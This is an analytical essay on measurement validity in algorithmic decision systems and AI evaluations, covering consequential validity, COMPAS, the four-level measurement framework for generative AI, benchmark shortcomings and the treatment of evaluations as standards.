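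Teachers have good reason to drill pupils for a test once their jobs depend on the scores. Jacobs and Wallach, citing Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, report that this happened and that schools manipulated their scores. The scores can then become worse evidence of what pupils have learned, and people may start to think that good teaching simply means raising scores. Jacobs treats both effects as part of one feedback loop, but they need different evidence. Researchers could check for score inflation by giving pupils an unfamiliar test of the same material. To show that the idea of good teaching had changed, they would have to study what principals and parents believe, and Jacobs offers no such study.

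Jacobs sees the same danger in the word "fair". If a company certifies a system as fair under a narrow definition, people may accept unequal results that they would otherwise have questioned. This is plausible, and Jacobs and Wallach similarly worry that buyers will adopt certified systems without examining them. But neither paper tests how people respond to the label.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

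Many measurement theorists accept that a measurement's consequences matter but deny that they affect its validity. NAGB, the board that oversees national school tests in the United States, illustrates the objection with an imaginary cancer test that is very accurate, but many people who test positive kill themselves. The suicides are a terrible consequence, but they don't make the test any worse at detecting cancer.

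In *A Misunderstood Grail*, Popham takes validity to be about the inferences people draw from scores, and he titled his 1997 article on consequential validity "Right concern-wrong concept". In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a stricter definition that also leaves out consequences. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results.

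Their definition creates a further problem for Jacobs. If fairness is several conflicting ideas, it may not be a single attribute that could cause anything, and a fairness score would then fail as a measurement whatever its effects. Jacobs could reply that companies and agencies have to judge whether systems are fair anyway, and need some way to examine those judgements. That seems right to me in practice, but it makes a fairness score look more like a policy standard than a measurement of something in the world.

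In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick answered the charge that including values overloads the concept of validity. He argued that values are already part of what scores mean. Labelling a score "intelligence" or "competence" makes a judgement about people, and that judgement affects what others do with the score. Validation should therefore make such values explicit.

But Messick warned against treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, and he counted a bad consequence against validity only if it came from a flaw in the measurement. The flaw may be that the test leaves out something relevant or picks up something irrelevant, as when a science test with difficult wording gives low marks to poor readers who know the science. He considered the bad consequences of an accurate measurement to be problems of social policy, so he would agree with the critics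 about the cancer test.

Jacobs and Wallach go further, asking what world people wish to live in and holding that people should not use measurements whose consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Suppose an accurate test showed that a poor district had weaker teachers, and the district fired them without being able to replace them. Messick would call this a policy failure, while Jacobs and Wallach could call it a failure of consequential validity.

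The disagreement is partly about who should decide what "validity" means. Shepard (2016) defends including test use in the definition, and argues that an official definition helps even those who reject it, because they have to acknowledge when they depart from it. That is a good reason to have a shared definition, but a narrower one would have the same advantage.

Most of Jacobs's argument holds even if the critics are right. Choosing past salary or an arrest record as a measure is still a decision that affects people, whatever the study of those effects is called. Harm can still be a sign that a measurement is flawed, as the low scores in poor schools may be. If teaching to the test makes scores a worse guide to learning, even a strict critic has to count that against the inferences people draw from the scores.

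Jacobs would lose the claim that consequences belong to the technical side of measurement. A developer could then certify that a score is accurate and leave its effects to the buyer, which is risky because public agencies often buy software without deliberating about the policies in it. Welner offers a solution. He argues that officials should validate the policy use of a test as well as the test itself, and he considers this practical point much more important than the terminology.

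### Robustness and responsibility

Jacobs discusses robustness much more briefly, describing it as how well a system performs, perhaps across different contexts. She argues that treating robustness as purely technical hides the fact that choosing a test is an act of governance. She gives no worked example, and combines several questions that engineers would test separately, such as whether a system generalises to new data and whether it is ready to use.

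COMPAS is the missing example. ProPublica found that, among people the software rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Whether COMPAS is judged robust there depends partly on whether anyone compares its results for men and women.

New York State began piloting the software for people on probation in 2001 and by 2010 had extended it to every probation department outside New York City. It did not publish a comprehensive statistical evaluation until 2012, when the software was already in wide use. That study covered more than 16,000 people and found the software 71% accurate, but it did not examine racial differences, so it could not reveal a racial disparity. A state spokeswoman said the study was meant only to check that the software suited New York's probation population.

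Jacobs's account of responsibility is even less developed. She declines to judge between the properties a responsible system might have, and proposes starting from harms because this draws attention to risk and power. She also warns that naive attempts at inclusion can cause further harm, and that better benchmarks for auditing are an awkward way to pursue accountability. But she never proposes a way to measure responsibility, so there is no operationalization to check for content validity.

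Starting from harms also leaves open the hardest decision, how to weigh one harm against another. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in criminal risk assessment does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. Among the Black and white defendants in Broward County, COMPAS produced 1,154 false positives and 993 false negatives. At a ratio of 2.6, the total harm from false negatives was about twice that from false positives, and at 15 it was about thirteen times as much. A county that accepted the higher ratio would have reason to lower the cut-off and detain many more people who would never have reoffended.

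## Applying the argument to evaluations of AI models

COMPAS and EVAAS score people, but from 2023 Jacobs also applied the argument to scores given to AI models. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how often it does something harmful, and a benchmark is a shared set of test tasks for comparing models. Companies and governments use the results to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Safety is as abstract a construct as employee quality, so someone has to decide which measurements will represent it.

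In July 2023 Jacobs organised a workshop on measuring safety with Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). According to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, 32 people from universities, companies and government took part. The sociologist Mona Sloane described an audit of two tools that infer job applicants' personalities. Both inferred a different personality from a person's résumé than from the same person's LinkedIn profile. The tools were therefore unreliable, but making them consistent might not make them valid, because psychologists dispute the whole idea of personality.

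In October Jacobs helped to lead a second workshop, in Washington, on the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST, the US standards agency, had released this guide in January to help organisations manage the risks of AI. The framework's Measure function covers how they track those risks. According to Northwestern University's *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023), the organisers wanted to create a testbed, a controlled setting for assessing AI systems. One session, described in TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), covered how to turn qualitative findings into scores.

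### Four levels of measurement

A detailed method followed two years later. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. Jacobs is the last of the paper's 20 authors. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
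2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states what observable things will count as evidence.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as instructions for human raters, classifiers and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Jacobs and Wallach had already asked designers to state which understanding of a construct they were using. The new framework makes this a separate stage, which researchers finish before they build a test. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a test.

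The main example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces. The background concept covers every social group and every view of what is demeaning. To narrow it, the researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and define demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends people, or threatens their sense of security or dignity.

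Nobody could count instances of that definition consistently, so the researchers look to fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns they can recognise. These include comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, which is the number of times the pattern occurs in one of the chatbot's answers. The score for an answer is the sum of the indicators:

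D = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Here cⱼ is the count for pattern j, and k is the number of patterns. Summing D over many answers gives the total for the sample. This completes the systematized concept before anyone has written any code.

At the third level, the researchers decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are trained to spot such patterns, members of the three groups know what it is like to be the target, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. Whoever does the counting needs written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find ambiguities in them.

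The researchers also have to choose which answers to score. A sample from ordinary use shows how often a typical user will see demeaning text, while a sample from people trying to provoke the chatbot is more useful to engineers who want to prevent such text. The two samples could give very different numbers for the same chatbot, so a published score means little unless the company states which sample it used.

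### Where outsiders can object

Wallach and colleagues expect people who are not engineers to find it easiest to take part at the second level. In their example, disabled reviewers might notice that the list of patterns omits a common one, calling disabled people "inspirational". A study that Remi Denton, a Google researcher, had described at the July 2023 workshop makes this plausible. In the study, 56 people with disabilities talked to chatbots, whose responses kept returning to physical disability and the wish to be "fixed". One chatbot produced a story about a man with no legs who becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. The story doesn't compare anyone to an animal or a disease, so the original list could miss it.

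An omission like this can reverse a result. Suppose that, in a thousand answers, model A compares people to animals, objects or diseases 30 times and never calls anyone inspirational. Model B makes 10 such comparisons but calls disabled people inspirational 35 times. On the original list, B looks better, with 10 instances to A's 30. Adding the extra pattern raises B's total to 45 and leaves A's at 30, so A looks better. The total also counts calling someone inspirational and comparing them to an animal as equally bad, and a reviewer could dispute that without knowing how a language model works.

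Outsiders have a harder time objecting at the third level. For instance, a programming error might drop one indicator from the total, and finding the error would probably take a technical audit. At the fourth level, people can object to how a company uses the numbers. A company that used them to suppress demeaning text might also block answers to disabled people who had asked for help writing about their own lives.

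The framework lets people object but does not require anyone to act on their objections. Wallach and colleagues tell readers with no time or budget that they can use it without consulting social scientists or anyone else, though they advise consultation when the stakes are high. A company could therefore write a convenient definition and meet it, like the bank that tests only its approval rates. A written definition would at least give critics something specific to attack. But Wallach and colleagues do not test whether evaluations built this way predict harm better, or whether outsiders would change them. They also warn that better measurements will not automatically lead to better policy.

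### Do current evaluations have these problems?

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are well-known benchmarks that test language models for stereotyping. Wallach and colleagues point out that the benchmarks' definitions of a stereotype are too general to settle difficult cases. The crowdworkers who helped to build the benchmarks had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype, and they may have reached different answers from one another.

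Tests of mathematical reasoning differ in what they are meant to measure. The MATH benchmark is meant to measure problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath is meant to measure AI's potential to contribute to mathematical research. A high score on MATH is weak evidence that a model could contribute to research. Wallach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which models' scores on numerical problems rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data. Those scores lacked discriminant validity, because how often a number appears should have nothing to do with reasoning. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones in that study, so it is more useful as an example of what to check for than as evidence about what today's scores mean.

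In other cases the problem is an arbitrary threshold. Researchers measure how often a model repeats its training data because repetition matters for privacy and copyright. They have to decide how long a passage must be to count, perhaps 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50. Neither figure follows from the idea of copying, just as the eight-foot fence didn't follow from the idea of secure housing for lions. A company that picks the higher figure will report less copying from the same model.

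Wallach and colleagues chose these examples to make their point, so they cannot show how common such problems are. A broader survey comes from Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, who looked for measures of 11 ethical principles in computing research. They screened 1,618 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and found 791 measures in 257 of them. About 90% of the measures concerned just four principles:

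| Principle | Number of measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |

The other seven principles, including dignity and responsibility, shared only 79 measures. Jacobs never proposed a way to measure responsibility, and few other researchers seem to have either.

The survey also recorded which part of a system each measure examines. Over half (57.3%) examine the model and 42.6% its output, but only 25.4% examine what happens between the output and the person using it. (Some measures examine more than one part.) Of the fairness measures, 87.5% examine the model or its output, yet people often experience the harm elsewhere, such as when a loan officer acts on a score. Rismani and colleagues add that many measures come with no guidance on what result is unacceptable. Users of those measures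 then have to choose the cut-off themselves, which may decide the outcome, as it did with Dana's promotion.

This is good evidence that researchers measure some values far more than others, and often measure them far from where the harm occurs. It doesn't show how accurate the 791 measures are, because Rismani and colleagues classified them without testing their validity. They also looked only at published research, and companies may use different tests.

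Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report a similar gap in evaluations of generative AI. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of these evaluations took account of how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered its wider context, though researchers may well have narrowed the gap since. The paper uses misinformation to explain why this matters. Researchers can check whether a model's statements are true by reading its output, but they have to study readers to learn whether people believe the false ones, and platforms to learn how far those statements spread.

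### Evaluations as standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that evaluations have so much influence on policy, despite such problems, because companies and officials talk about them as if they were standards. A standard, in their sense, is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, such as those published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if people accept them. ISO seeks that acceptance through voting rules, a required balance of interests and procedures for dealing with objections.

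In other industries, experts usually agree on a standard, then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that with AI, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the agreement. A company can write and publish a test on its own, and officials may then defer to it as they would to a standard. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion "the standards metaphor".

They think it also changes who counts as an expert. If a company's test of child safety has the authority of a standard, the company seems qualified to decide what child safety requires. People who have worked on child protection, civil rights or consumer law for years then lose influence to AI experts. The authority the company gains also makes it easier to argue that the industry can regulate itself.

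Abdu and Jacobs support this mainly with public statements. OpenAI described itself as "leading the way in safety" and cited its work on child safety, bias and elections as examples. The software platform Hugging Face hosted a leaderboard where users could tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs benchmarks, called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". In June 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations central to its work.

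These examples show that people use the language of standards to talk about evaluations. They are weaker evidence that this language has shifted power, because Abdu and Jacobs do not trace a decision that officials would otherwise have left to child-protection or civil rights experts. They also do not sample statements systematically, as Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs did with papers on race.

Abdu and Jacobs's reading of Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee is also open to question. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs take this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the money "to ensure a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which a supporter of regulation could also want.

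Evaluations differ from standards less than they first appear to, as Abdu and Jacobs partly accept. From around the 1980s, groups of private firms began writing their own standards to avoid the slow process of consulting everyone. Large companies have also backed complicated standards that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve their problems, particularly because it would strengthen the rhetoric that already gives evaluations their authority.

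Their two main proposals are for policymakers. They should ensure that meaningful standards exist before anyone writes the evaluations, and set up procedures that give a range of interests, especially the public's, a say in both the standards and the evaluations. Experts in AI, experts in the relevant harm and the people it affects would help turn a concept into a test. Officials would have to ask both whether a system meets its goals and whether those goals serve the public.

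The first proposal would have prevented the problem with the census, where the Bureau consulted people about epsilon but not about what confidentiality meant. Its main difficulty is time, because a committee that represents everyone may take years to agree, and Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers expect a new benchmark to lose much of its value within months. A sensible compromise would be to take time to agree on what counts as harm but let technical staff update the test questions quickly. Someone would still have to check that the new questions fit the agreed definition.

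In *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification* (2026), Abdu and Jacobs also study how government agencies justify their use of algorithms. They examine over 50 years of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They argue that agencies' everyday ways of defending their authority help determine what people accept as legitimate, and that adopting algorithms has changed this. If so, an agency that relies on AI evaluations may also be changing the reasons it gives the public to trust it.

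### Would better tests be enough?

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that the whole approach of overseeing AI through measurement is flawed, because the people who measure AI models work under the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives as the people who build them. If they are right, a better definition of demeaning text will not solve the problem, because evaluators will still be under pressure to produce a good score.

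The cost of testing gives some support to this view. Running HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford, once on the 30 models it covered in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Anthropic and Microsoft kept the fees down by letting the evaluators run their models for free. An evaluator who depends on free access has a reason not to offend the companies that provide it.

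Car safety suggests that the problem can be managed. Carmakers also compete and want good results, but in 1966 US legislators passed a law that led to a federal safety agency. Its staff regularly tested cars, and by the early 1980s their work had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires. The construct of safety also changed. People first blamed drivers for accidents, then asked how well cars protected their occupants, and later, in Europe, included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues use this history to argue for stronger institutions and for monitoring AI systems after release. The comparison has limits, since a car has a fairly clear purpose while a general AI model can do thousands of things, but it shows that the people who measure a product don't have to share its manufacturer's incentives.

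Others are content with the tests they have. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". That defence is reasonable in research, where benchmarks have helped people pursue shared goals and a misleading score may only waste some effort. It is much weaker when a government uses the score to decide what to buy or a company uses it to decide what to release. An imperfect test is better than none if its users know what it leaves out, but it can do more harm than good if they treat the score as final, as Sarah Wysocki's school district seems to have done.
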